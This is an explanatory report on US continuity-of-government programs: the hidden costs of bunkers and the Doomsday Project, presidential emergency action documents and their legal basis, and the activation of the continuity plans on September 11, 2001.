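*Atomic Audit* (1998) is the result of a four-year project led by its editor, Stephen Schwartz, at the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington. It counts the cost of building, deploying and controlling nuclear weapons and of defending against other countries' weapons, as well as the cost of dismantling, waste, compensation for victims, secrecy and congressional oversight. Brookings' *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* (1998) gives the total as $5,481.1 billion through 1996, in 1996 dollars, or $5,821 billion with the expected future costs of dismantling and cleanup. The smaller figure is about 29 percent of all American military spending in those years, according to *Nuclear Reckoning*, a review of the book in *Issues in Science and Technology*.

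This total has no separate line for continuity of government. In the breakdown reproduced in *Estimated Minimum Incurred Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Programs, 1940-1996* by NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, $831 billion went on targeting and controlling the weapons and $937 billion on defending against attack. The book discusses emergency command posts in its chapter on targeting and control, so government bunkers presumably belong under the first heading, along with intelligence and communications systems. NTI lists civil defense as a main part of the second, along with air defense, missile defense and antisubmarine warfare.

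The total is also too rough to show what the bunkers cost. Schwartz (1998), in *The Hidden Costs of Our Nuclear Arsenal*, called it "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the government had never tried to track these costs and many records were patchy or missing. His largest unknown was what share of spending on ordinary forces to count as nuclear, since many units handled both nuclear and conventional weapons. The researchers assumed 15 percent, which came to $1.2 trillion. Assuming 20 percent would have added $400 billion, nearly 40 times the reported cost of the 1980s continuity program after adjusting for inflation.

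The researchers' best source was a formerly classified Pentagon database of the annual cost of every major defense program. The Pentagon set it up in 1962, after workers had finished much of Raven Rock and nearly all of the Greenbrier bunker.

### Four ways to hide a bunker in a budget

The simplest way to hide spending is a classified budget line. Congress approves a sum, but only members with the right clearance may read what it is for. *Disaster Agency Focused Mainly on Nuclear War* (Lipman and Jaspin, 1993) described one in the budget of FEMA, the federal disaster agency. Each year it was a single entry, "submitted under a separate package", and over ten years the entries totaled $1.3 billion. Only 20 members of Congress had the clearance to know that the money was for keeping the government running during a nuclear war.

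Officials can also put the money in the account of an agency with a different job. The Army funded the account that paid the Greenbrier's staff, although the bunker was for Congress. A recent case is better documented because The Washington Post's *Records reveal $600M estimate for Trump’s ballroom project, with half from taxpayers* (2026) drew on the contractor's estimates. In October 2025, President Trump had the East Wing of the White House demolished to build a ballroom with a bunker underneath. He said in March 2026 that private donors would pay for all of it. An estimate from earlier that month put the cost at $600 million. It assigned $155 million of this to the Secret Service and $149 million to the White House Military Office, while the budget for the president's residence would cover another $3 million.

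In July 2025 a White House lawyer told colleagues that she had added a line to the contract language "to tie the project more closely to security-related issues", since the Secret Service was paying. Three contracting experts told The Washington Post that demolishing the East Wing seemed to fall outside the Secret Service's mission. The White House replied that donors were giving about $400 million for the ballroom. The White House budget office may move money between accounts if the new use fits the original purpose, but experts quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the extent of these transfers unusual. The program was not secret, since the White House had announced from the start that the Secret Service would provide security features. But its July 2025 announcement left out the bunker and put the cost at $200 million, while the contractor's estimate that month was $270 million.

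A private company can serve as cover for both the workers and the money. The Greenbrier's caretakers worked for Forsythe Associates, a television repair firm invented by Army intelligence, and the construction money went through a railway that already did business with the military. Such payments look like they are for an ordinary service. Private firms are also not subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request documents from federal agencies.

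The fourth method is to describe the construction as ordinary maintenance. In September 2010 workers began digging a hole several stories deep beside the West Wing of the White House. The General Services Administration, which manages federal buildings, described the work as a $376 million project to replace wiring and update the air conditioning. Congress had provided the money in late 2001, after the September 11 attacks. A screen hid the site until the work ended in 2012, and subcontractors had to cover the logos on their vehicles. An anonymous source told reporters in 2011 that the work was for security.

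In The Washington Post's *Secret White House bunker undercuts Trump’s ballroom lawsuit, ex-officials say* (2026), three former officials said the government had secretly finished a bunker under the White House complex during Barack Obama's presidency and had hidden the work from many lawmakers. Two of them said it was more than 60 feet down and could house dozens of people for up to several weeks. Ronald Kessler, a journalist who wrote about the bunker in 2018, described a food supply that would last months.

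The officials did not publicly connect this bunker with the excavation of 2010, but the dates and the depth fit, and a second project of that size on the same grounds would probably have been noticed. They spoke anonymously to rebut Trump's claim that the White House needed a new bunker, so they had a reason to stress how good the existing one was. The official explanation may be true but incomplete, because a bunker also needs wiring and air conditioning. It is not known how much of the $376 million was spent on the bunker, or whether other accounts paid for part of it.

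### The Doomsday Project

Continuity planning had once been much more open. In 1955 President Eisenhower led 15,000 officials to sites outside Washington for a civil defense drill, and newspapers ran front-page photographs of him conferring in a tent, according to the Alicia Patterson Foundation, which funds journalists. President Reagan's program, which he authorized in a 1982 directive, was secret from the beginning. A new National Program Office ran it with help from Oliver North, an aide on the National Security Council.

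Its main aim was to preserve a chain of command through a nuclear war lasting six months. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who had written about the command system's weakness, said the government still had to control enough nuclear forces at the end to have leverage over the Soviet Union. This was far harder than what was required of the Greenbrier, which had fuel for about six weeks. The six-month requirement followed from the idea of a controlled war, in which small numbers of weapons would be fired over weeks or months. A government in such a war would need to keep moving, resupplying and receiving reports for as long as the enemy kept attacking.

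Steven Emerson's 1989 investigation of the program for U.S. News & World Report found serious communications flaws, cost overruns and security problems, according to the archive of IRE, an association of investigative reporters. In November 1991, CNN reported that the office had spent $8 billion on a system of shelters and communications for the country's leaders, and that officials had still been unable to get it to work the previous winter, according to AP's *Secret Agency Devises Plan for Post-Attack Government* (1991). The House Armed Services Committee and the Army had begun investigating irregular contracts in 1987. Tom Golden, who worked in the office and cooperated with them, then became the subject of four investigations himself, which the committee and the Army concluded were retaliation.

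In April 1994 Tim Weiner of The New York Times reported that the Pentagon would close the Doomsday Project that October. The Roanoke Times' *Doomsday Plan Dead* (1994), a reprint of his article, puts the cost at $8 billion over 11 years, or about $730 million a year. The Los Angeles Times' *'Doomsday Project' Reportedly Scrapped* repeats Weiner's figure.

The $8 billion figures from CNN and Weiner are probably not independent either. CNN's broadcast came about two and a half years before Weiner's account, and at $730 million a year the office would have spent nearly $2 billion more between the two. Spending may have almost stopped, or the $8 billion may have been a planned total, but most likely the people who talked to reporters kept repeating the same number. None of the accounts gives a year-by-year budget or a figure for how much was wasted.

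FEMA's spending is easier to trace. Its $1.3 billion paid for, among other things, about 300 vehicles in five mobile units, with generators, satellite equipment and trucks built like bank vaults. Each unit could operate for a month without support, but planners had a six-month war in mind. After the first month, a unit would have depended partly on a tanker that could pump diesel from surviving service stations. It is unclear whether the $1.3 billion is part of the $8 billion or in addition to it.

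Lipman and Jaspin's claim that FEMA had devoted most of its time and money to the secret program seems too strong. They found that less than a third of its employees worked on the program, and the program's average of $130 million a year is about 30 percent of the $436 million that FEMA requested for its operating programs in fiscal 1993. They also calculated that the agency spent almost $12 on the program for every dollar it spent responding to natural disasters. That would mean only about $11 million a year for disasters, but FEMA requested $292 million for its disaster relief fund in 1993, so the comparison must leave that fund out.

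Their account of Hurricane Andrew, which struck Florida in August 1992, is more damaging. The city manager of Homestead asked for 100 hand-held radios because the town had only one working telephone, but the radios never came. FEMA had vans that could send coded messages to military aircraft on the other side of the world, and it used them to give officials in Miami electricity and 36 telephone lines. Most FEMA employees who worked on the hurricane did not know what equipment their agency had.

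The 1994 closure ended the project but not the planning, which continued with terrorism as its main concern.

### The sums in today's money

The table below converts each sum to 2025 dollars using yearly averages of the consumer price index, rounded to two significant figures. The index rose from 30.2 in 1962 to about 322 in 2025, so a 1962 dollar becomes about $10.70. For sums spent over several years, the conversion assumes equal spending in each year. Because the index measures general consumer prices, digging the same tunnel today might cost considerably more or less than the converted figure.

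Documented sums come from the responsible agency or its budget, while estimates come from press accounts, unnamed officials or researchers. The plans include Reagan's civil defense proposal. The Defense Monitor's *President Reagan's Civil Defense Program* (1982) put its cost at $4.2 billion over seven years and warned that it could exceed $10 billion.

| Site or program | Original sum | 2025 dollars | Kind of figure |
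|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne Mountain, construction, to 1966 | $142.4 million | $1.5 billion | Documented (NORAD) |
| FEMA's secret program, 1983–92 | $1.3 billion | $3.6 billion | Documented (budget entries, added up by Lipman and Jaspin) |
| White House excavation, 2010–12 | $376 million | $540 million | Documented, but purpose disputed |
| Raven Rock, to 1954 | $35 million | $420 million | Estimate |
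| Greenbrier bunker, to 1962 | $14 million | $150 million | Estimate |
| Cheyenne Mountain, electronics, 1982–98 | About $1.9 billion | $4.9 billion | Estimate |
| National Program Office, 1983–93 | $8 billion | $22 billion | Estimate (unnamed officials) |
| All nuclear targeting and control, 1940–96 | $831 billion in 1996 dollars | $1.7 trillion | Estimate (*Atomic Audit*) |
| All defense against nuclear attack, 1940–96 | $937 billion in 1996 dollars | $1.9 trillion | Estimate (*Atomic Audit*) |
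| Deep center for 300 people, 1963 | $310 million | $3.3 billion | Plan, never built |
| Reagan's civil defense proposal, 1982 | $4.2 billion | $14 billion | Plan |

If the $8 billion figure is right, the National Program Office cost about fifteen times as much as digging and equipping Cheyenne Mountain, because electronics, vehicles and people had become much more expensive than excavation.

The rows should not be added up, because the large totals from *Atomic Audit* probably include some of the smaller sums, and the $8 billion may include FEMA's money. Most of the figures for single sites also leave out decades of wages, fuel and repairs. Mount Weather is missing because no figure for its construction cost is well documented.

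### What secrecy did to auditing

Even if every file were declassified, no one could calculate an exact total, because much of the equipment had several uses. AUTOVON, the military telephone network, carried routine calls every day, and Cheyenne Mountain was used mainly to warn of an attack. An accountant would have to decide what share of each one's cost to count as continuity of government, much as Schwartz's team had to choose 15 percent for ordinary forces.

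Some of the files may also have been destroyed. The Black Vault, a website that collects declassified documents, obtained 906 pages on the National Program Office from the FBI. When its owner asked for more, the FBI said any further records had been destroyed in 2009. The Defense Intelligence Agency released one page and withheld the rest as classified.

Outside researchers have had to work around such gaps. *Atomic Audit* put nuclear spending in fiscal 1998 at $35.1 billion, an estimate the Defense Department disputed on the day of publication, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Study Challenges US Nuclear Costs* (1998). The Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, later counted at least $52.4 billion for fiscal 2008. Its count had a category that covered continuity programs but left out all classified spending.

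Secrecy also hampered the people inside the program. The Doomsday Project combined more than 20 "black programs", each known to only a handful of people, and a Pentagon agency had to fit them together across the White House, the CIA and several departments. Blair said that "no one knew what anyone else was doing" and that it was hard to learn even the technical characteristics of some of the plans. An auditor with so little information could check whether a contractor had delivered a radio, but not whether it would work with another program's radio, and nobody outside the program could easily find that out before the money was spent.

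Still, secrecy was not the only cause of waste. The electronics upgrade at Cheyenne Mountain was not secret, yet it ran years late and far over budget. Systems that must connect many organizations often go wrong, whether or not they are secret. But Congress could read about the upgrade's failure and question the next request. Similarly, the House Armed Services Committee was able to refuse to pay for the deep center near the Pentagon in the 1960s because it knew about the plan.

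The government had good reasons to hide some details. A list of the places where FEMA kept its vehicles or the delivery address for a bunker's generators would have helped an attacker. A yearly spending total would have revealed far less. Schwartz proposed that Congress require the White House budget office to audit all nuclear weapons costs every year, and pointed out that Congress had never held a hearing on the cost of the overall program. Since 2007 the United States has published its total national intelligence budget each year while keeping nearly all the details secret, and it could do the same for continuity of government.

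## Presidential emergency action documents and legal authority after an attack

A president who survived a nuclear attack in a bunker or an aircraft would have needed missile crews, governors and bankers elsewhere to obey him. They would have had to know who was president and whether his orders were legal. Congress addressed the first question, though not very well, in the Presidential Succession Act of 1947. To address the second, government lawyers have written presidential emergency action documents (PEADs) since the 1950s. These are secret orders, proclamations and messages to Congress, drafted in advance for a president to sign in an emergency.

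### Who would be president

Under the 1947 law, the Speaker of the House comes after the vice president in the line of succession. The president pro tempore of the Senate, usually the majority party's longest-serving senator, is next, followed by cabinet members in the order Congress created their departments. The line now has 18 places, from the vice president to the secretary of homeland security.

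The president's designated successors all work in Washington, and most sit in one room when the president addresses Congress each year, so one cabinet member stays away. The practice dates from the Cold War, but the absentees' names have been public only since the 1980s. In 1997, Agriculture Secretary Dan Glickman stayed at his daughter's apartment in New York with an officer carrying the equipment for nuclear orders. Glickman later recalled that his escort left once the speech was over. Keeping a successor in New York protects against a bomb in the Capitol, but in a nuclear war New York would have been as likely a target as Washington.

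The 1947 law also leaves room for rival presidents. A cabinet secretary acting as president must give way if a Speaker or president pro tempore becomes available. If the Speaker had died and the surviving members of the House elected another, the new Speaker could have replaced a secretary who was already directing a war. Some constitutional scholars argue that members of Congress should not be in the line of succession, because the Constitution lets Congress name only an "Officer" as successor, which they take to mean someone in the executive branch. The secretary and the new Speaker, in separate bunkers, could therefore each have had a serious legal claim to the presidency.

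Nuclear forces could not wait for a court to settle questions of legal authority after an attack. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower approved instructions that let certain senior commanders use nuclear weapons if an attack left no time to reach him. The instructions did not authorize anyone to ration food, close banks or hold prisoners.

### If Congress could not meet

Each house of Congress needs a majority of its members to do business, and the House of Representatives counts only living members. If an attack killed 300 of its 435 members, 68 of the remaining 135 would be enough to pass a bill. If those 300 were alive but injured or cut off, the House would need 218 members present and could not do business. In 2005 the House adopted a rule that allows a smaller quorum after a catastrophe, but no court has decided whether the rule is constitutional.

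Governors in most states can fill empty Senate seats at once, but only an election can fill a seat in the House. When more than 100 House seats are vacant, another change in 2005 requires special elections within 49 days, which is slightly longer than the diesel in the bunker for Congress would have lasted.

The journalist James Mann reported in 2004 that President Reagan's secret continuity program had trained teams to leave Washington, each with a cabinet member ready to act as president. One participant told Mann that the planners had decided it would be easier not to reconstitute Congress.

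That would have left a president with little clear authority for new measures. In *Restoring Congressional Oversight Over Emergency Powers*, Goitein (2024) told a Senate committee that at least 172 countries have constitutional provisions for emergency rule, but the United States has no such separate regime. Its Constitution gives the few explicit crisis powers to Congress. A president may defend the country against a sudden attack, but in 1952 the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman's seizure of steel mills during the Korean War. Congress instead passes standby laws that a president can activate, which Goitein compares to an advance medical directive.

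The nearest precedent for acting without Congress is from the Civil War. In April 1861, while Congress was out of session, President Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right of prisoners to have a court review their detention. Congress did not explicitly authorize the suspension until March 1863.

### Orders drafted in advance

Most of what the public knows about PEADs comes from records collected by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University where Goitein works. The government has never declassified a PEAD, and none has leaked, so the center relies on other documents that mention them. These documents show that PEADs began under Eisenhower as part of the plans for responding to a nuclear attack, and that later administrations extended them to other emergencies. FEMA describes them as final drafts, each with a Justice Department cover sheet addressed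 to the president.

The powers in past drafts were sweeping. Some had a basis in statute, but the Constitution gives others to Congress or denies them to the government altogether.

| Power in past drafts | Law that might support it | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop publishing the Federal Register, the official journal of government orders | A 1956 law covering attacks and threatened attacks | People might not know which orders bound them |
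| Detain "alien enemies" | Alien Enemies Act of 1798 | Covers only noncitizens from a hostile nation |
| Detain other "dangerous persons" | Emergency Detention Act of 1950 | Congress repealed it in 1971 |
| Suspend habeas corpus | The Constitution's exception for rebellion or invasion | The exception is among the provisions on Congress |
| Impose martial law | No law that clearly does | An 1866 ruling bars military trials of civilians where civilian courts are open |
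| Issue a general warrant for searches and seizures | None | The Fourth Amendment requires warrants to be specific |
| Declare a state of war | None | The Constitution gives this power to Congress |

A nuclear war would have weakened some of these objections. For example, the 1866 ruling would not have settled what the Army could do in a city whose judges were dead. But a president's order would also have covered undamaged cities unless the drafters limited it to places where the courts had closed, and nobody outside the government knows whether they did.

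A draft message to Congress, by contrast, has no force until Congress acts on it. FEMA also kept a file of model legislation for crises other than the nuclear attack covered by its "Plan D". The file would have saved the president from having to find lawyers during a disaster, but the legislation could have taken effect only if Congress was still able to vote.

### Standby administrators and censors

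Eisenhower also chose people in advance to carry out emergency orders. In 1958 he secretly named about ten men, most of them from private business, to run new agencies after an attack. Frank Stanton, the president of the CBS television network, was to run communications, and Theodore Koop, a CBS vice president, was to run censorship.

Stanton and Koop had relevant experience, Stanton in broadcasting and Koop in the Office of Censorship during the Second World War, but their legal position was much weaker. Congress had not created the agencies, and the Senate had not confirmed the men who were to lead them. A letter from Eisenhower might have persuaded officials to obey his appointees while he was in office, but it is less clear why they should have done so under another president. The incoming Kennedy administration reportedly found out about the arrangement by accident.

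The government set up the Office of Censorship under Eisenhower and later renamed it the Wartime Information Security Program to avoid the word "censorship." After a nuclear attack, its eight officials would have had authority over all American media and every message entering or leaving the country. They and their staff would have worked in a basement bunker at Western Maryland College, now McDaniel College, in Westminster, Maryland. The bunker was first under the college infirmary and later under a science building.

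Eight people could have set rules but not enforced them. The wartime Office of Censorship employed more than 14,000 people at its peak, mainly to read mail and cables crossing the border, and left newspapers and radio stations to follow a voluntary code. The new program would have had wider powers over the press, but an attack would have destroyed some of the telephone lines and post offices it needed. The program's funding ended in 1974, but the government kept its several thousand square feet of the science building until about 1990.

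### What later revisions changed

The best evidence about later PEADs comes from the presidency of George W. Bush, whose officials reviewed them in 2004, 2006 and 2008. The Brennan Center's *New Documents Illuminate the President's Secret, Unchecked Emergency Powers* (2022) draws on more than 500 pages released by Bush's presidential library. The library withheld another 6,000 pages in full, so the center saw about 8 percent of the material.

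The released pages mention a PEAD based on section 706 of the Communications Act, which lets a president shut down or take over "any facility or station for wire communication" in a war or threat of war. The administration seems to have added three more on the same subject. The law's wording dates from the Second World War, and the Brennan Center warns that a president could stretch it to cover the internet. One official wrote that the law was "very broad", but the records do not show that anyone drafted an order to shut down the internet.

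The evidence on habeas corpus is also indirect. According to a June 2008 memo, Justice Department lawyers were still revising one document because of a recent Supreme Court opinion. The center infers that this was *Boumediene v. Bush*, a decision that month confirming that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could challenge their detention in court. The inference is reasonable, and it suggests that a draft on suspending habeas corpus had survived from the early Cold War. But it doesn't show whether the lawyers kept the claim that a president could act without Congress.

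Officials also looked at a 1978 law that allows limits on passport use. They linked at least one PEAD to the national emergency that Bush had declared after the September 11 attacks, so by then the drafts were no longer only for nuclear war. The reviews added eight documents and apparently withdrew none, bringing the total to 56, where it still stood in 2017.

The missing pages may matter more than the released ones. William Arkin, a journalist who has studied secret government sites, noticed that the released records dealt mainly with civilian agencies. He thought any plans for the military would have been classified at a higher level. The current text of every PEAD is secret, as is any legal opinion supporting it.

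### Preparation or temptation

Few people who know the documents can defend them in public, but drafting orders in advance has clear advantages. A president with minutes to act does not have to write an order from memory, and officials who have read a draft can object while there is still time. In 1984 Attorney General William French Smith objected to a draft executive order that would have given FEMA a much larger role in emergencies, saying it went beyond the agency's proper function. An order improvised during a crisis might not have had that review.

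However, Smith worked for the same president who would have signed the order. The Brennan Center has found no sign that the relevant committees of Congress have ever seen a PEAD, although the law requires the government to tell at least some members about even its most sensitive covert operations. Courts have not tested the documents either, because they rule on actual disputes and nobody can easily challenge an order that no president has signed. The steel case took about eight weeks from Truman's seizure to the Supreme Court's decision, with every court in Washington open. After an attack, a similar case might take much longer, and people could be detained throughout.

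Critics also worry about a president using the drafts in a lesser emergency. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, writes that leaders who want to rule by decree may exploit a crisis or invent one. The National Emergencies Act of 1976 does not define an emergency, so the legal bar for declaring one is low. The Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, in *Senate Report 118-316* (2024), counted 43 national emergencies in effect, 40 of them concerning sanctions. Congress can vote to end an emergency, but since 1985 the president has been able to veto that decision. President Trump used this veto in 2019, after declaring an emergency to pay for a border wall that Congress had declined to fund.

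A national emergency declaration gives the president access to more than 130 powers that Congress has already granted, but a PEAD that claims any other power would need a separate legal basis. Critics fear that officials would obey such an order before a court could stop it. Most of the proposed reforms would keep the drafts in place but show them to Congress, so its lawyers could find the weakest legal claims in advance without making the plans public.

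### Bills, warnings and lawsuits up to 2026

In July 2020 Senators Edward Markey and Michael Bennet introduced the *REIGN Act of 2020* to require disclosure of new PEADs to Congress within 30 days of approval. The House passed a broader bill containing the proposal in December 2021, but the Senate did not. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the REPUBLIC Act, which would have required disclosure and repealed the president's power over communications. It would also have ended national emergencies after 30 days unless Congress approved them, except those that relied only on the main sanctions law, which are by far the most common kind.

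The REPUBLIC Act also made an exception for an attack that left Congress physically unable to meet. Under the text published by the U.S. Congress, the 30 days would begin only when Congress convened again. The exception is hard to avoid, since a country under attack may need emergency powers for longer than a month. But it would have given a president who wanted to keep those powers a reason not to help Congress reassemble.

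Two House bills of 2025 revived the disclosure requirement. The *Congressional Power of the Purse Act* (2025) would require the president to send existing PEADs to two committees within 15 days and new ones within three days. Its broad definition of PEADs includes unwritten plans, which would be difficult to submit. The bill would keep the communications powers but require the president to declare a national emergency before using them. congress.wiki's summary of the other bill, the *National Emergencies Reform Act of 2025*, warns that the bill's time limits on emergency powers could delay a rapid response. Congress has enacted none of these bills.

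Warnings about misuse of PEADs increased before the 2026 midterm elections. Abramsky (2026), in *The Shadowy Powers that Trump Could Use to End American Democracy*, reported that two former White House officials, Mark Medish and Joel McCleary, feared Trump might declare an emergency around the elections and activate PEADs. In The Daily Beast's *Ex-Trump Official Sounds Alarm on ‘Doomsday’ Plan White House Can Exploit*, Miles Taylor, a former Homeland Security chief of staff, recalled an official who had imagined federal forces surrounding polling places. The White House did not respond to the outlet. These predictions come from people who oppose Trump and do not establish what the current drafts allow.

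The reporter Seymour Hersh, in *The Secret 'Doomsday Book' That Enables Trump's Abuses of Power*, goes further, claiming that the Trump administration has used PEADs since it took office, including for immigration arrests. His article relies on a study by McCleary, but McCleary described their activation to Abramsky as a future danger. The administration has cited public laws for its deportations, including the Alien Enemies Act in March 2025. Hersh's claim is unproven without a document or a second source.

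Another dispute could make such claims harder to check. In April 2026 the Justice Department declared the Presidential Records Act unconstitutional and said Trump no longer had to comply with it, according to American Oversight's *Americans Deserve to Know What Their President Is Doing* (2026). American Oversight, a group that sues for government records, and the American Historical Association challenged the opinion. In May a federal court in Washington granted their request for an emergency order, American Oversight reported. Because of the act, Bush's library held the records of his PEAD reviews and had to consider releasing them. If the Justice Department eventually wins, historians may have no similar records from later presidents.

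## The activation of continuity plans on September 11, 2001

The United States has activated its continuity plans on a large scale only once, on September 11, 2001, nearly ten years after the Cold War ended and against an enemy without missiles. That morning, hijackers flew airliners into the World Trade Center in New York at 8:46 and 9:03 and into the Pentagon at 9:37. A fourth airliner, United 93, crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. Washington kept its electricity, telephone exchanges and nearly all its officials, so the attacks were a much easier test than the nuclear strike the planners had prepared for.

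The most careful public account is by the 9/11 Commission, the bipartisan panel that investigated the attacks and reported in 2004. It reconstructs, almost minute by minute, where people were and whom they were talking to. But according to its *Notes*, the commission did not investigate the continuity plans, except as needed to follow key officials. Most of what is known about the mountain sites comes from participants and reporters.

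### The vice president goes underground

The bunker under the East Wing of the White House dated from 1942. At 9:33 a.m., a supervisor in the control tower at Reagan National Airport, across the river, warned the Secret Service that an unidentified aircraft was heading for the White House. The officer who took the call was about to press the alert button when the tower said that the plane was turning south. The plane then began to circle back, and just before 9:36 agents pulled Vice President Dick Cheney out of his chair. He entered the tunnel to the bunker at 9:37, as the plane hit the Pentagon.

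An airliner flying at 300 miles an hour covers five miles in a minute. If the plane had flown straight on, it would probably have reached the White House while Cheney was still at his desk. Mount Weather, 50 miles away, was too far to reach in time, but he could run to the White House bunker, even though it was old and shallow.

Cheney stopped in the tunnel to use a secure telephone and reached the bunker's conference room at about 9:58. But Norman Mineta, the transportation secretary, testified that he had found Cheney there at about 9:20. According to *9-11*, a blog post by oredigger61, photographs released later contradict Mineta because they show Cheney in his office until shortly before the Pentagon was hit.

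At 9:59 an officer from the White House Military Office joined the Pentagon's conference call and requested continuity of government measures, a fighter escort for Air Force One, and fighter patrols over Washington. The request came 73 minutes after the first crash and four minutes before the last one, so the attack was over before most of the evacuations began, and nobody was hunting for the leaders as they moved.

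People who sheltered in the White House bunker later recalled that crowding caused carbon dioxide to build up, and staff had to send some of them out. Laura Bush, the president's wife, wrote that its steel doors closed with a hiss and "an airtight seal", as KIOS's *Trump's ballroom fight sheds new light on an underground White House bunker* (2026) recounts. Garrett Graff, a historian of continuity planning, says in WTOP News' *Beneath Trump's ballroom legal case* (2026) that the bunker was meant only for short stays. The plan was to move the president from the White House to somewhere an enemy would not know to look.

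### Three conference calls

The White House, the Pentagon and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs civilian air traffic control, each set up a conference call before 9:30. None of the calls included the right people from both the FAA and the Defense Department until at least 10:00. One witness described the White House and Pentagon calls as "competing venues for command and control".

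The Pentagon's main call about the attack began at 9:37. The people it needed took a long time to arrive:

| Official or agency | Joined the call or reached a command post | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Cheney | About 9:58, in the bunker's conference room | Waited in the tunnel for a call to the president |
| General Richard Myers, acting head of the armed services | Shortly before 10:00 | Staff were trying to locate him |
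| FAA | 10:17 | Equipment problems and missing secure telephone numbers |
| Donald Rumsfeld, secretary of defense | Shortly before 10:30 | Went to the parking lot to help with the rescue, then to two other rooms |
| General Ralph Eberhart, commander of NORAD | After his command had received the shoot-down order | Was traveling to Cheyenne Mountain |

The FAA's representative had no responsibility for hijackings and no access to the people in charge. President Bush told the 9/11 Commission that he could not reach Rumsfeld for a while, and that his line to Cheney's conference room kept cutting off. No explosion or electromagnetic pulse had damaged these links. A nuclear attack would have added such damage to the problems of missing phone numbers and absent officials.

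### The shoot-down order

Between 10:10 and 10:15 a military aide told Cheney that a hijacked plane was 80 miles from Washington and asked for permission to engage it. Cheney agreed. In an oral history excerpted by Bunk, a history website, Commander Anthony Barnes recalled asking him again to be sure. The plane was United 93, which had already crashed, but the Secret Service did not know this because it was relying on a projection of the plane's path.

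Orders to use force normally pass from the president to the secretary of defense and then to a military commander, and the vice president has no part in that chain. Cheney and Bush both said that Bush had approved shooting down hijacked airliners in a call before Cheney gave the order. The 9/11 Commission found no written record of that call, although Cheney's wife and his chief of staff were both taking notes near him. It acknowledged that the records were incomplete, and Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, remembered hearing Cheney's side of such a conversation. Bush confirmed the order in a call logged at 10:18, after Joshua Bolten, the deputy chief of staff, suggested that Cheney check with him.

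The order reached NORAD's headquarters for the northeastern United States at 10:31, by instant message. Officers there were unsure what it meant for the pilots and did not pass it on. The fighters already over Washington had orders only to identify aircraft. Meanwhile, the Secret Service had asked the Air National Guard to send up more fighters from Andrews Air Force Base. An agent relayed instructions by telephone that he understood to come from Cheney, and pilots who took off from 10:42 were free to decide for themselves whether to shoot. Bush and Cheney said they had not known about these fighters, and there is no evidence that NORAD's headquarters or the Pentagon's command center knew about them.

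At 10:39 Cheney told Rumsfeld that the pilots had the order to shoot down hijacked planes and had already "taken a couple of aircraft out". He was wrong on both points. If United 93 had not crashed, it would probably have reached Washington between 10:13 and 10:23, at least eight minutes before the order got to the northeastern headquarters.

Other false reports spread over the same links. At about 10:30, officials in the bunker heard that another hijacked plane was five to ten miles away, and Cheney again gave permission to shoot down what turned out to be a medical helicopter. Cheney also told Bush of a threat to Air Force One, which the Secret Service later traced to a misunderstanding by an officer in the White House Situation Room. Bush's press secretary publicly called the threat "real and credible" the next day, and later said he had learned only weeks afterward that it was unfounded.

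Rumsfeld had less trouble with his own order to raise the readiness of the armed forces worldwide. Participants in the conference call learned of it at 10:43, were told to hold off at 10:45, and heard at 10:46 that it was back in force. Rumsfeld had decided that he had the authority to give the order, and he briefed Bush at 11:15. This was easier because both men were alive and nobody disputed who was president.

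### Where the leaders went

Bush was visiting a school in Sarasota, Florida, when the attacks began. Air Force One took off at about 9:54 with no destination, and its crew tried to climb as fast and high as possible. Bush wanted to return to Washington, but the Secret Service and Cheney persuaded him not to. According to *Wartime*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report, the plane turned west at about 10:10 and landed at Barksdale Air Force Base in Louisiana at about 11:45. The room the base proposed for his statement had no telephones or electrical outlets, so staff found another, and he recorded the statement instead of giving it live.

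Bush flew next to Offutt Air Force Base in Nebraska, the former headquarters of Strategic Air Command, and arrived at 2:50 p.m. The Secret Service wanted somewhere he could stay for several days, and Offutt had good command facilities and beds for 50 people. He met his advisers by secure video at about 3:15, more than five hours after leaving Florida. Cold War officials had doubted that a president would leave Washington in an emergency. Bush was already away, but he overruled his aides later that afternoon and flew back, and at 8:30 he addressed the country from the White House.

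Helicopters took Dennis Hastert, the Speaker of the House and next in line after Cheney, to Mount Weather, and other congressional leaders followed. Robert Byrd, the president pro tempore of the Senate and next after Hastert, went home instead. Colin Powell, the secretary of state and next after Byrd, was in Peru. The Pentagon sent Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, to Raven Rock, while Rumsfeld stayed in the burning building.

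The people who might have had to take over were dispersed reasonably well, but this depended partly on luck and happened too late to protect them from the four planes. Most members of Congress had no instructions. Police cleared the Capitol, and members stood on the lawns, went home or gathered at the Capitol Police headquarters. White House lawyers had worried in 1957 about how to tell members where to go, and Congress still had no working method in 2001.

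### A hundred officials underground

The continuity plan also sent civil servants to shelters, and they stayed much longer. On March 1, 2002, The Washington Post reported that about 100 civilian managers were living and working in secret outside the capital. The story caused a sensation, but the Federation of American Scientists (2002) noted that U.S. News & World Report and the Cleveland Plain Dealer had both reported the activation the previous October. The Post's article added far more detail. Bush confirmed the arrangement on the day the story ran, and Dawn's *Shadow govt in USA working since Sept 11* quotes him as saying he had an obligation to make sure there was "an ongoing government" if an attack on Washington succeeded.

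The first group of officials left for the underground sites immediately after the attacks. Most were senior career managers rather than political appointees, according to Government Executive's *Career managers, executives staff underground government* (2002). The Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that between 70 and 150 people were usually on duty at two fortified sites, depending on the level of threat. They worked underground, away from their families. Replacements began in late October or early November, most commonly at 90-day intervals. White House officials took shorter turns of three or four days, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Shadow government exists outside DC*. It describes a large underground office divided among the agencies, and Woodward mentions the stale air.

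Choosing career managers made sense because they knew how their agencies paid people, kept records and bought supplies. But they were not in the presidential line of succession, so the plan still needed a surviving political leader to give them orders. A government official said Bush did not expect to hand over to them, and he never did. The rotation showed that agencies could keep a small staff in place for months. It was a much weaker test of endurance, because the sites could receive deliveries, the staff could go home, and the departments in Washington were still governing.

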